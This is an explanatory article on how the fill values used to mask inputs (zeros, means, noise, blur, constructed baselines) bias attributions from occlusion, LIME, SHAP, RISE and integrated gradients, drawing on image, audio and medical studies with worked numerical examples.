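# Neutral perturbations in classifier explanations: interpolation, noise and plausible null inputs

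## Why must something replace the part of an input that is hidden?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one or more classes, such as "goldfish" for a photograph or "rain" for a recording. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their many internal numbers from labelled examples. Nobody can simply read the reasons for a decision from those numbers, so many explanation methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. They hide part of the input, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. If the probability of "goldfish" falls sharply when the fish's head is hidden, the head presumably mattered.

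An image with its middle hidden is still a full grid of numbers, so other numbers must replace the hidden ones, and the classifier responds to the replacements too. A neutral perturbation would remove evidence without adding any. Researchers have tried black, grey, blur, noise, averages and generated content, and the choice can change the explanation.

### Why a region cannot simply go

A classifier receives an input as a list of numbers, called features. In a colour photograph, these are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. In a recording, they may be the cells of a spectrogram, a grid showing the strength of each frequency at each moment. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, describes a basic network that multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, applies a non-linear function,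 and repeats these steps at the next layer. The network's final output is one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. When several classes can be true at once, as with sounds, the network instead converts each logit v separately into a probability q, where v = ln(q / (1 − q)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of one half.

An attribution assigns each part of the input a score for how much that part contributed to the classifier's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents these scores as one signed number per feature.

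A region usually can't just be deleted, because the classifier's arithmetic requires a fixed number of input values. In Harbecke's illustration, the input has three numbers and the first weight matrix is 3 by 4, so the multiplication is undefined if one number is removed. The image network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes a crop of exactly 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and its fully connected layers need exactly 9,216 values from the layers before them. One could cut out a strip and stretch the rest to the right size, but that would move most of the other pixels too. More generally, Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values.

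Some speech and text classifiers are exceptions because they accept inputs of varying length, so one could cut out a word and close the gap. Even then, people often overwrite the word instead. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) write an utterance without one of its words as x \ xᵢ, the usual notation for removing an element from a set. But they actually set the word's audio samples to zero, which leaves digital silence of the same duration. Harbecke uses separate symbols for an input without a feature and an input with a replacement feature, which at least makes the substitution visible.

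Another way to avoid the problem is to train a separate classifier for every subset of the features. That takes 2^d classifiers for d features, which is too many to train for images. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) observe in *Explaining by Removing*, the outputs for the subsets also no longer come from the classifier that needed explaining. They found 26 explanation methods based on removing features and listed 14 ways of simulating the removal.

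### The masking equation

Where hiding means overwriting, one line describes it:

x' = m · x + (1 − m) · b

Here x is the original input, b is the fill (the values that replace whatever is hidden), and x' is the masked input that the classifier receives. Many papers call the fill the "baseline" or the "reference". The mask m has one entry for each feature. An entry of 1 keeps the original value, 0 replaces it with the fill value, and anything in between blends the two. Multiplication is entry by entry. If the input is (0.9, 0.5), the fill is (0.6, 0.1) and the mask is (0, 1), the classifier receives (0.6, 0.5).

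This equation replaces the hidden features instead of removing them. The first term is what remains of the input, the second is the fill, and the classifier returns a single output for their sum. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) conclude that every output is therefore a joint response to both. None of the three common fills they tested was neutral.

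Covert and colleagues set a formal condition for removal: the output must not depend on the hidden values. A fixed fill meets this condition because it discards those values, but blurring fails because a blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. The condition doesn't restrict what replaces the hidden values, so a fill of bright red stripes would meet it as well as plain grey.

### How the main methods use masked inputs

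Sliding-window occlusion is the simplest case. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the usual score, which is the class score for the original image minus the score for the masked one, stored at the position of the patch. Pastor and colleagues do the same with spoken words. For the command "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the location "bedroom" by 0.997, and silencing "heat" lowered it by 0.323. The drop for "heat" could occur because the network uses that word to recognise the room or because it responds to an abrupt silence at the end of the sentence, and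 the subtraction can't distinguish between these explanations.

LIME hides many parts at once. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) divides an image into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, and greys out random subsets of them. The classifier scores each altered image. LIME then fits a linear model to those scores, with one on-off variable per superpixel, and gives more weight to altered images closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attributions. Descriptions of what replaces a hidden superpixel differ even for this one method. Ribeiro and colleagues describe it as greyed out, while Lundberg and Lee say it takes the average of neighbouring pixels.

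SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. Begin with all of them hidden, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the output rises when feature i appears. Its Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

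The sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible. Beyond about 20 features, the full sum is usually too large to compute, so a variant called KernelSHAP evaluates a sample of masks and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. The fill is used to compute v(S). Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as an average over the values that the hidden features could take, but a single fixed fill is common in practice. *The Query Channel* (2026) writes both LIME and KernelSHAP in the form of the masking equation, with a fill that is often zero or the dataset mean. For CT scans, *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) sets every removed block to −1024 Hounsfield units, roughly the value of air.

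*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) skips the subtraction. It multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and takes a pixel's attribution to be the average class probability over the masks that keep it. Each mask is a coarse grid of zeros and ones, enlarged smoothly so that the image dims gradually towards black. Because the fill is zero, the second term of the masking equation drops out of the formula, but the classifier still receives an image whose hidden pixels are black. In discussing how to test explanations, Petsiuk and colleagues warn of "spurious evidence", such as an oval region on a plain canvas that may lead a classifier to answer "balloon".

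Integrated gradients looks different at first, since it hides no region. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a reference input b, for images usually an all-black one, and move in a straight line from b to x. Along the way they add up the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output F changes with each feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

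In practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral well enough. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), the output for the input minus the output for the reference. Each point on the line is αx + (1 − α)b, which is the masking equation with every entry of the mask equal to α. The reference therefore plays the same role as a fill, and it affects the attributions in a similar way. Wherever a feature already equals the reference, the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) is zero and so is the attribution. With a black reference, black pixels always get zero attribution, however much the network relies on them. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates this on ImageNet photographs.

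### One input, two rankings

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how much hangs on b. Let the score be 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the input (0.9, 0.5). The score is then 1.8 + 1.5 = 3.3. Hide one feature at a time and subtract, as in occlusion:

| Fill | Score with x₁ hidden | Score with x₂ hidden | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
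| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first feature matters more when the fill is zeros, but the second matters twice as much as the first when the fill is (0.6, 0.1), even though the model and the input are the same in both rows. A uniform fill of 0.5 removes the second feature from the explanation because that feature's value is already 0.5.

For a linear score, each attribution is the weight times the difference between the feature and its fill, w(x − b), so the first feature ranks higher only while 2b₁ − 3b₂ is below 0.3. The ranking depends on the fill under other methods too. Shapley values with a fixed fill and integrated gradients give the same numbers as the table, and so does LIME's regression if it keeps both terms. RISE gives different numbers because it averages outputs, but its ranking also flips. With masks that keep each feature half the time, the two features score 2.55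 and 2.4 under the zero fill, and 2.7 and 3.0 under (0.6, 0.1).

Both rows can be right, because they compare the input with different references. The zero fill compares it with an input where both features are absent, if zero does mean absent. If (0.6, 0.1) is the average of the data, the second row compares the input with a typical one. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives this second result, with the average in place of b. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients assigns one half to each feature when the reference is (0, 0), but assigns everything to the second feature when the reference is (1, 0). They call both answers valid relative to their references and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

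### When the masked input is unlike any real one

The linear score in the example follows the same rule for every input, so its output can be interpreted whatever value replaces the hidden feature. A neural network, however, learns its rule from particular data, and its output is unreliable for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike its training data. Masking easily produces such inputs. For example, if two features are always equal in real data, replacing one with zero turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), a combination that never occurs in that data.

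Sundararajan and colleagues recognised that altering pixels may lower a classifier's score simply because the network saw nothing like the altered image in training. They report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish the effects of altering the data from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

A realistic replacement value can still produce an unrealistic input. Air is common in CT scans, and *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* uses it because it is physically meaningful and adds no false dense tissue. But air with straight edges in the middle of an organ is unusual, and the same paper acknowledges that such hard masking may introduce out-of-distribution artifacts. Zero can be a worse choice because it may not correspond to anything real. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics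 for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that it has no physical meaning in a thermal image.

The human eye is also a poor guide to whether a fill is empty. Black and grey patches look empty to people, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that they still carry information for a network, so what counts as empty depends on the network and its training data. A fill can therefore add evidence of its own, or make the whole input so strange that the output reveals little about the hidden part. This leaves the question of which fill, if any, removes information without adding some.

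## What do zeros, averages and strong noise add to an input?

People who run an explanation tool often don't choose a fill, because the software has a default. In MATLAB, a common program for numerical work, the tool described in MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* by default slides a patch a fifth of the image's size across the image and fills it with the mean of the input data in each colour channel. ReX, a tool that searches for a small set of pixels sufficient for the classifier's answer, fills masked regions with 0 by default. ReX's *Configuration* recommends 0 for images and a separate "spectral" option for spectra. For many image classifiers, zero and the average are much the same colour.

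### What zero stands for

Software usually rescales an image before the network receives it. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it divides each pixel value p by 255, subtracts the channel's mean μ and divides by the channel's standard deviation σ:

z = (p/255 − μ) / σ

ReX inserts its zero after this rescaling. The ImageNet means are 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, so z = 0 corresponds to p = 255μ, or about (124, 116, 104). This slightly warm mid-grey is the average colour of the photographs. Black would be z = −μ/σ, which is about −2.1 for red, −2.0 for green and −1.8 for blue. But ReX subtracts means only if the user supplies them, and otherwise 0 is black. Readers can therefore tell what colour a "zero fill" is only if the paper also describes the rescaling.

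The same ambiguity affects sound. *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to train speech recognisers on spectrograms with strips masked out. The method first shifts each spectrogram to a mean of zero, so masking with zero is the same as masking with the mean, as the paper notes. If the zeros are inserted before this shift, while the values still represent the strength of each frequency, they mean no sound.

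In a table of medical measurements, zero may be an extreme value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of blood sugar. A model may have correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, so it would treat a zero in place of a hidden reading as a sign of a life-threatening condition instead of a missing measurement.

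### What a classifier predicts from fill alone

One direct test of a fill is to replace the whole input with it and look at the classifier's predictions. García-Peguinho and colleagues did this for sound in September 2026, using three classifiers trained on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips with 527 classes. One was the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), which was trained with SpecAugment because it overfits without it. The other two were versions of PANNs, a family of pretrained audio networks, that differed only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment.

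The test set had 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes such as bagpipes, frying food and whispering. The researchers applied each fill to the spectrogram before converting it to the form that the classifier needs:

- The zero fill sets every masked value to zero, so it is digital silence.
- The mean fill holds each frequency at its average strength over the clip.
- The Gaussian noise fill draws a random strength for each frequency and moment, scaled to that frequency's average strength in the clip.

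The table shows the two leading classes when the whole clip is masked, with the mean confidence in each (these values need not add up to one).

| Classifier | Zeros | Mean | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence 0.608, Music 0.269 | Mains hum 0.691, Hum 0.598 | White noise 0.466, Noise 0.176 |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence 0.327, Music 0.186 | Buzzer 0.216, Hum 0.173 | White noise 0.342, Static 0.234 |
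| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music 0.187, Silence 0.035 | Sine wave 0.512, Siren 0.226 | Static 0.229, White noise 0.159 |

Most of these answers are reasonable descriptions of the fill. Zeros are silence, though it is harder to see why they should be labeled music. The mean fill removes every change over time, which leaves a steady hum or tone. The random fill is more or less static noise.

With zeros, the fully masked input and the output are identical for every clip. The mean and noise fills take their strengths from the clip, so some information about the hidden sound survives. With the mean fill, AST's most common answer for frying food was "mains hum", at 0.83, but for owls it was "sine wave", at 0.39. An owl's call presumably has a few strong frequencies, which remain strong after averaging. How often clips shared the same top answer also depended on the classifier. "Mains hum" came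 first for 857 of the 1,100 clips with AST, but the most common top answer with PANNs without SpecAugment, "buzzer", came first for only 273. Noise gave more consistent results than the mean fill, with "white noise" first for 969 clips on AST.

García-Peguinho and colleagues define a fill without information as one that gives every class a probability of one half. This is a strange target for an audio classifier, since a clip with nothing in it should arguably get a low probability for bagpipes. The results would be awkward even under a weaker standard, because each fill raises the probability of particular classes. An explanation of "mains hum" or "static" would start from a reference that already contains evidence for that class.

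Photographs give similar results. *Back to the Baseline* tested ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, on images made only of fill, and the network confidently predicted classes for most of the fills.

### What happens when only part of the clip is masked

Explanation methods rarely mask everything, so García-Peguinho and colleagues also examined the classifiers' outputs for partly masked inputs. They divided each spectrogram into 25 rectangular blocks and masked each block with 50% probability. They drew 32 masks for each of 300 placements of the block boundaries, which gave 9,600 masks per clip and about 95 million masked inputs across all the clips, fills and classifiers.

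Each output is a list of 527 logits, which one can treat as a point in a space with 527 dimensions. Let v₀ be the output for the fully masked clip, v₁ the output for the original and v the output for a partly masked one. The line from v₀ to v₁ has direction d = v₁ − v₀, and the masked output has moved from the starting point by Δv = v − v₀. The study splits this movement in two:

τ = (Δv · d) / ‖d‖²

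d⊥ = ‖Δv − τd‖

The first number, τ, is the progress along the line, from 0 at the fully masked output to 1 at the original. The second, d⊥, is the distance from the line. Dividing d⊥ by the total distance ‖Δv‖ gives the perpendicular fraction.

Suppose there are only two classes, rain and hum. The fully masked clip has logits (0, 0), the original has (4, 0) and a half-masked clip has (2, 1.5). The rain logit has covered half the distance from the fully masked clip to the original, so τ = 8/16 = 0.5. The hum logit has risen by 1.5, which is all perpendicular to the line between those two clips. The total movement is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5, so the perpendicular fraction is 1.5/2.5 = 60% and the fraction along the line is 2/2.5 = 80%. These sum to more than 100% because lengths at right angles add as squares.

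Across the fills, the average perpendicular fraction in the real data was 41 to 53% for AST and 67 to 77% for the two PANNs classifiers. LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE use only the score of the class they explain, so they can't detect changes in the rest of the output.

Those percentages don't measure the fill's share of the output. García-Peguinho and colleagues describe the classifier's unobserved responses as driven by the fill, but a perfect fill could produce perpendicular movement too. For example, suppose a clip has a dog barking in the first half and rain in the second, and its logits for dog and rain are (2, 2), or (−4, −4) when everything is masked. If a perfect fill covers only the rain, the logits should be (2, −4). The movement from the fully masked output is then (6, 0), the line runs in the direction (6, 6), and 71% of the movement is perpendicular. This happens because the two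 sounds are in different parts of the clip, not because the fill added anything.

Comparing the fills on the same clips with the same masks gives better evidence against them. With only 2.5% of the clip retained, AST's logit for the correct class had already covered about 52% of the distance to its original value under the noise fill, and 36% under the mean fill. When masks kept more than 75% of the clip, noise pushed the correct class above its score for the untouched recording. LIME and KernelSHAP fit additive models, which requires the output to move roughly in proportion to the amount retained. Even where it did, as with PANNs without SpecAugment under the mean and noise fills, the perpendicular movement remained large.

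The distance from the line affects each method differently because the methods sample and weight masks differently. For AST, this distance generally shrinks as more of the clip is visible, and LIME gives the most weight to nearly complete inputs. For PANNs, the distance is greatest when about half the clip is masked. KernelSHAP gives such masks less weight, which should reduce the effect, while RISE weights all masks equally and mostly samples ones that hide about half the clip.

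### What SpecAugment changed

SpecAugment includes masked inputs in a speech recogniser's training data to help it tolerate small losses of sound. In one of the settings Park and colleagues used, each masked strip covers up to 27 of 80 frequency channels or up to 100 time steps.

In the PANNs pair, this training made zeros less disruptive. Confidence in "silence" for a fully zeroed clip fell from 0.327 to 0.035, while confidence in "music" hardly changed. García-Peguinho and colleagues also found that, under zeros, the standard deviation of the distance from the line between masks of the same clip fell from 14.6 to 7.5, and the distance became much smaller when little of the clip was visible. They interpret this as learned tolerance of zeros. That explanation is plausible, but Park and colleagues' zeros are average values and the audio study's zeros are silence, so a network may respond to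 them differently.

Training with masks hardly changed the distances for the mean and noise fills. It also didn't make the mean fill more neutral, since the classifier's answer to a clip made entirely of that fill went from "buzzer" at 0.216 to "sine wave" at 0.512.

SpecAugment training also made the perpendicular movement under zeros more complex, which would make it harder to correct. Without SpecAugment, the movement followed a fairly simple pattern that occupied the equivalent of fewer than nine of 526 possible dimensions, and one direction accounted for 32.1% of its variance. That direction was nearly the same whether the mask kept a little of the clip or a lot, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. It might be possible to estimate this pattern and subtract it. After SpecAugment training, the movement spread over about 18 dimensions and the similarity fell to 0.71.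 Nobody has yet shown that a correction works in either case.

### What the audio study leaves open

The study did not test interpolation, which estimates masked values from their visible surroundings, and the noise it used was strong. The random strengths follow a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) whose scale is the clip's average at each frequency. The noise is therefore about 80% as strong as the clip on average (√(2/π) ≈ 0.8), and in a quiet passage it may be much louder than the sound it replaces. It is not surprising that a classifier trained to recognise white noise detects it. Faint noise over an interpolated region could have a quite different effect.

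The researchers picked the 22 classes for variety instead of sampling them at random. They also chose not to score any explanations. Such scores usually require masking the input again with some fill, which García-Peguinho and colleagues consider circular. The study therefore shows that classifiers respond to these fills, but not how wrong the fills make a particular explanation.

### Black patches and imaginary mazes

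Jain, Salman and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in photographs four years earlier, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They gave the name "missingness bias" to the systematic shift in predictions caused by the masking itself rather than by the loss of the hidden evidence.

In their main experiment, the researchers hid 16×16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A convolutional network slides small filters over the whole pixel grid, so they blacked out the hidden patches. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a unit called a token, so they could leave out the hidden patches' tokens without filling anything in.

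When random patches covering half of each photograph were black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated classes, especially "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Loss of evidence can cause mistakes, but it doesn't easily explain why photographs of unrelated things produce the same one. The black patches may themselves suggest a class, since scattered black squares look a bit like a crossword.

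Jain and colleagues measured the damage in three ways:

- They calculated the entropy of the predicted classes, which is high when predictions spread evenly over the classes and low when they pile up on a few. (A divergence between the predictions before and after masking would capture a similar shift.) ResNet-50's entropy dropped severely, while ViT-S kept a nearly even spread.
- They counted how often the prediction stayed the same. ResNet-50 changed its answer quickly even when the least relevant patches went first.
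- When the answer did change, they used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to check how closely the new class was related to the old one. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new answers were mostly irrelevant to the photograph. Those of ViT-S remained related.

This comparison changes both the network and the way patches are hidden. A further test in the same paper separates the two by blacking out patches for ViT-S as well. With the same black patches, ViT-S still showed much less bias than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and leaving out its tokens instead reduced the bias further.

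ResNet-50 showed much the same bias with other colours as with black. Jain and colleagues tried the mean colour of the dataset, one random colour per image, and a random colour for every pixel, which is strong noise. The bias also appeared with superpixels and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it weakened for very large patches.

The fill colour also affected the explanations. The researchers ran LIME with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the most important patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than random lists would. In another test, they blacked out the people in a dataset of everyday scenes and checked whether the network still found the other objects. ResNet-50's list of other objects changed more than the transformer's, although those objects were still visible.

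### How the colour and outline of a mask mislead

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2023) compared filling hidden patches with black and with grey, the ImageNet mean. The experiment hid random 16-pixel patches until none of the image was left, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy along the way. The average was 0.181 with black, 0.240 with grey, and 0.577 with a modified network that processes only the visible pixels. The same patches were hidden in all three cases, which suggests that much of the accuracy lost with black and grey was due to the fill.

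Blacking out the most important square patches first left average accuracy higher (0.340) than blacking out random ones (0.181), the reverse of the expected order. Important patches tend to lie together, so they form one large blot, while random patches form a maze-like pattern. With irregular segments instead of squares, accuracy was lower when the most important segments were removed first (0.124) than when random ones were (0.395), as expected. An experimenter who used only squares might have concluded that the important parts of a photograph matter less than random ones.

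A fill's colour can also suggest a particular class. Under black masking, ResNet-50 often classified the prairie grouse, a brown bird, as a black grouse, and it mistook the bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. The colour helps the classifier with other objects. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are generally grey, so a patch of the same colour in the right place looks fairly similar to the object it hides.

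The outline of the mask may also reveal the class. Covering a pair of sunglasses exactly with black leaves a black shape like a pair of sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi first masked the main object along its outline. They then cut the mask into four quarters and moved each to the opposite corner, which keeps its area and colour but destroys its shape. The broken mask usually exposes parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. For sunglasses and obelisks, it rose much less with black and grey masks than with the modified network. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher when a T-shirt-shaped patch hid the whole shirt than when pieces of the shirt were visible.

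An explanation would then overstate the importance of the visible background. The network still predicts "sunglasses" after the sunglasses are removed, so one might conclude that it relies on the face. Changing the patch's colour won't solve the problem as long as the patch stands out from its surroundings, because the outline remains visible.

### What blur leaves behind

Blurring replaces each pixel in the masked region with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so the region roughly keeps its colours and blends into the rest of the picture. Jain and colleagues found that blurred patches still biased ResNet-50, but less than constant colours did.

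Blur causes less disruption partly because it hides less. Jain and colleagues used a fairly strong blur, with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and could still roughly identify the correct label when they blurred the entire photograph, so a network may be able to as well.

Blur also hides fine detail but leaves uniform areas unchanged. Averaging three neighbouring pixels with values 0, 9, 0 replaces the 9 with a 3, while a row of 5, 5, 5 stays the same. As Sturmfels and colleagues note, integrated gradients with a blurred reference therefore gives more importance to fine detail and may give less to pixels that resemble their neighbours. A smooth blue sky would get almost no attribution even if the network used it to recognise an aeroplane.

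Adding noise to the original pixels, instead of replacing them with noise as the audio study did, has a similar weakness. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that blur and added noise preserve much of the information in a region, so they measure only how sensitive the network is to slight corruption. If a network has learned to recognise blurry dogs, blurring a dog's head will barely lower the score, and the head will get a low attribution even if the network relies on it heavily.

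## What would make a fill neutral, and can one fill pass every test?

The previous section's two main studies both found that common fills aren't neutral, but they defined neutrality differently. García-Peguinho and colleagues checked whether a fully masked clip left the classifier undecided about every class. Jain and colleagues checked whether masking changed how often each class was predicted across thousands of photographs. Other researchers want a fill that contains no features, one that looks real, or one that gives the output expected on average. A fill that meets one of these standards can fail the others.

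### A peak that is sometimes there

Suppose a classifier assigns samples to class A or class B from their spectra, which are graphs of signal strength against wavelength. Only one region of the spectrum matters. It contains a peak in 90% of class A samples and 5% of class B samples, the two classes are equally common, and the classifier has learned these rates perfectly.

In a set of 100 samples each from classes A and B, the peak appears in 90 A samples and 5 B samples, so the probability of A when the peak is present is 90/95, or 0.947. The other 10 A samples and 95 B samples have no peak, so the probability of A when the peak is absent is 10/105, or 0.095. If the region is unknown, the probability of A is 0.5.

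If we replace the peak with a perfect null region, a smooth stretch of spectrum with realistic noise and no peak, the classifier returns 0.095, not 0.5. Nothing in the input shows that the peak was replaced, and a missing peak is good evidence for B. A fill can therefore contain no features and still push the output strongly towards one class.

The peak's attribution is 0.947 − 0.095 = 0.852 against the null region and 0.947 − 0.5 = 0.447 against the unknown one. The first value is how much the output would fall if this spectrum had no peak here, which is probably what a chemist wants to know when checking whether the classifier relies on the peak. The second is how much seeing this region changed the prediction, compared with not knowing what was in it. Someone deciding whether the region is worth measuring wants something closer to this second value.

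### Undecided between what?

With two equally common classes, an undecided classifier outputs 0.5. With more classes, the undecided output depends on how the classifier reports its answer. *Back to the Baseline* requires that an image made only of fill give nearly equal logits for every class. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, use the distribution with the highest entropy, which gives each of C classes a probability of 1/C. The two criteria agree for a classifier that uses softmax, because softmax turns equal logits into equal probabilities. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each probability would be 0.001.

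For audio classifiers, which score each sound separately, García-Peguinho and colleagues use 0.5 for every class as the neutral output. If those scores are read as probabilities, the expected number of sounds in one clip is about 264 out of 527, but an ordinary clip has only a few.

The base rate is a more natural target than 0.5. If dogs appear in 1% of clips, a classifier with no information about a particular clip should give "dog" a probability of 0.01, which is a logit of −4.6. Measured against 0.5, this output would count as strong evidence against a dog, although it reflects only that dogs are uncommon.

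The peak example shows the difference if class A becomes rarer:

| | A and B equally common | A is 10% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) with the peak | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| P(A) without the peak | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| P(A) if the region is unknown | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The peak is 18 times as common in A as in B in both columns, so it is equally informative in both. It raises the logit from the base rate by ln 18, or 2.89, in both columns. Measured from a logit of 0, its contribution is 2.89 in the first column and only 0.69 in the second. The base rate is therefore the better reference for measuring how much evidence a feature provides.

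It still matters which population the base rate describes. A classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and ill patients learns a rate of 0.5, however rare the illness is outside the training data.

### A reference at the decision threshold

Another reason to depart from 0.5 is that people act on the output. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call a value α neutral if the decision maker chooses one way above it and another way below it. If a bank refuses a loan when the predicted probability of default is over 0.2, then α is 0.2, and the fill should be an input that the model scores at exactly 0.2. For an applicant who scores 0.35, the Shapley values add up to 0.15, the amount by which the score exceeds the limit. This total is easy to interpret, and neither 0.5 nor the base rate would give it.

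Many inputs usually give the same output, so Izzo and colleagues need a rule for choosing one. For a network with a single layer, they set each feature to its pth percentile if higher values raise the output, and to its (100 − p)th percentile if higher values lower it. The output changes continuously from its lowest value when p is 0 to its highest when p is 100, so some p must give α. For deeper networks, they apply the rule backwards through the layers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

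They tested this on synthetic data and on records of 29,351 credit card clients, with α set to 0.5. As they replaced more features, only their fill brought the size of the logit steadily down to zero on both datasets. They chose the fill to have a logit of about zero, so the end point was expected, but the steady decline was not guaranteed. In a separate test, they retrained the network without the features that each method ranked highest. Their fill did best on the credit data, while averaging over samples from the dataset did best on the synthetic data.

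A fill chosen for the classifier's output may be neither empty nor realistic. Izzo and colleagues' rule treats each feature separately, so it could produce a combination of high income and low credit limit that no real client has. In the peak example, a classifier whose output rises smoothly with the height of the peak would return 0.5 for a partial peak of the right height. That fill isn't empty, because it still contains part of a peak, and it isn't realistic if real peaks are always tall.

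Martino and Tschiatschek alter the original image in small steps that move the network's prediction towards 1/C for each of the C classes, and add up the gradients along the way. They don't have to choose a fill colour in advance, but they still have to check whether the final image reached the target.

### Empty and realistic at once

*Back to the Baseline* requires a fill to remove information while keeping the image close to the network's training data. It measures removal by how far the logits fall as the fill replaces more of the image. It measures closeness by the distance to the nearest training image, calculated from the network's internal features rather than raw pixels.

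It compared 11 fills, including constant colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. None did well on both measures. The fills that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

The study then constructed a fill for each network by searching for an image that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible. The logits then consist almost entirely of that layer's biases, the constants it adds whatever the input. This gave a better balance than the existing fills. But the images differed greatly between networks, and *Back to the Baseline* concludes that no single fill can carry zero information for every model. Even for one network, zero activations don't guarantee an undecided answer, because the biases need not be equal or match the base rates.

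A region with no features can still carry information, as the missing peak showed. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found that image networks also use the absence of concepts. It defines a neuron as encoding a concept's absence if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This needs only a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and a positive signal from somewhere else. For example, a network can recognise an Irish setter partly by its own snout and partly by the lack of a snout typical of another breed, such as a Sussex spaniel. Covering a spaniel's snout with a fill therefore removes evidence for "spaniel" but may also raise the score for "setter". An empty region is neutral only between classes that the network doesn't distinguish by missing features.

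In medicine, the absence of a signal can be a sign of disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of manometry, which records pressure in the oesophagus. Some patients lack the normal pressure pattern, so their recordings have low values where a healthy person's would be high. A fill of zeros resembles the illness. The input and the reference therefore differ little in the region a doctor should look at, and integrated gradients gives that region little attribution.

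Geiger and colleagues define "basic missingness" as a near-neutral output for the class, C(b) ≈ 0. Their stricter standard, "semantic missingness", also requires the reference to be a plausible input close to the original. For an ill patient's recording, this reference is a healthy version of the same recording.

The added conditions are sensible, but the first is ambiguous because Geiger and colleagues allow C to be either a logit or a probability. A logit of 0 means a disease probability of one half, while a probability of 0 means certainty that the disease is absent. A convincing healthy recording should therefore come close to meeting the condition if C is a probability, but fail it if C is a logit.

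### Matching the average

Another standard ignores what the fill looks like and considers only the output. If S is the set of visible features, the output with everything else hidden should be

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the average Lundberg and Lee use for SHAP, over what the hidden part could have contained given the visible part. In the peak example, 47.5% of all spectra have the peak and 52.5% don't, so the average is 0.475 × 0.947 + 0.525 × 0.095 = 0.5. If A makes up 10% of samples, the same calculation gives 0.1. The average equals the base rate when the classifier's probabilities are accurate and nothing informative remains visible.

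This is an average of outputs, so no single fill has to produce it. One would normally try many fills and average the results, but choosing the fills is a separate problem. Izzo and colleagues object that averaging over data doesn't let the user set the reference output. The bank with a threshold of 0.2 would get attributions relative to its applicants' average score rather than to 0.2.

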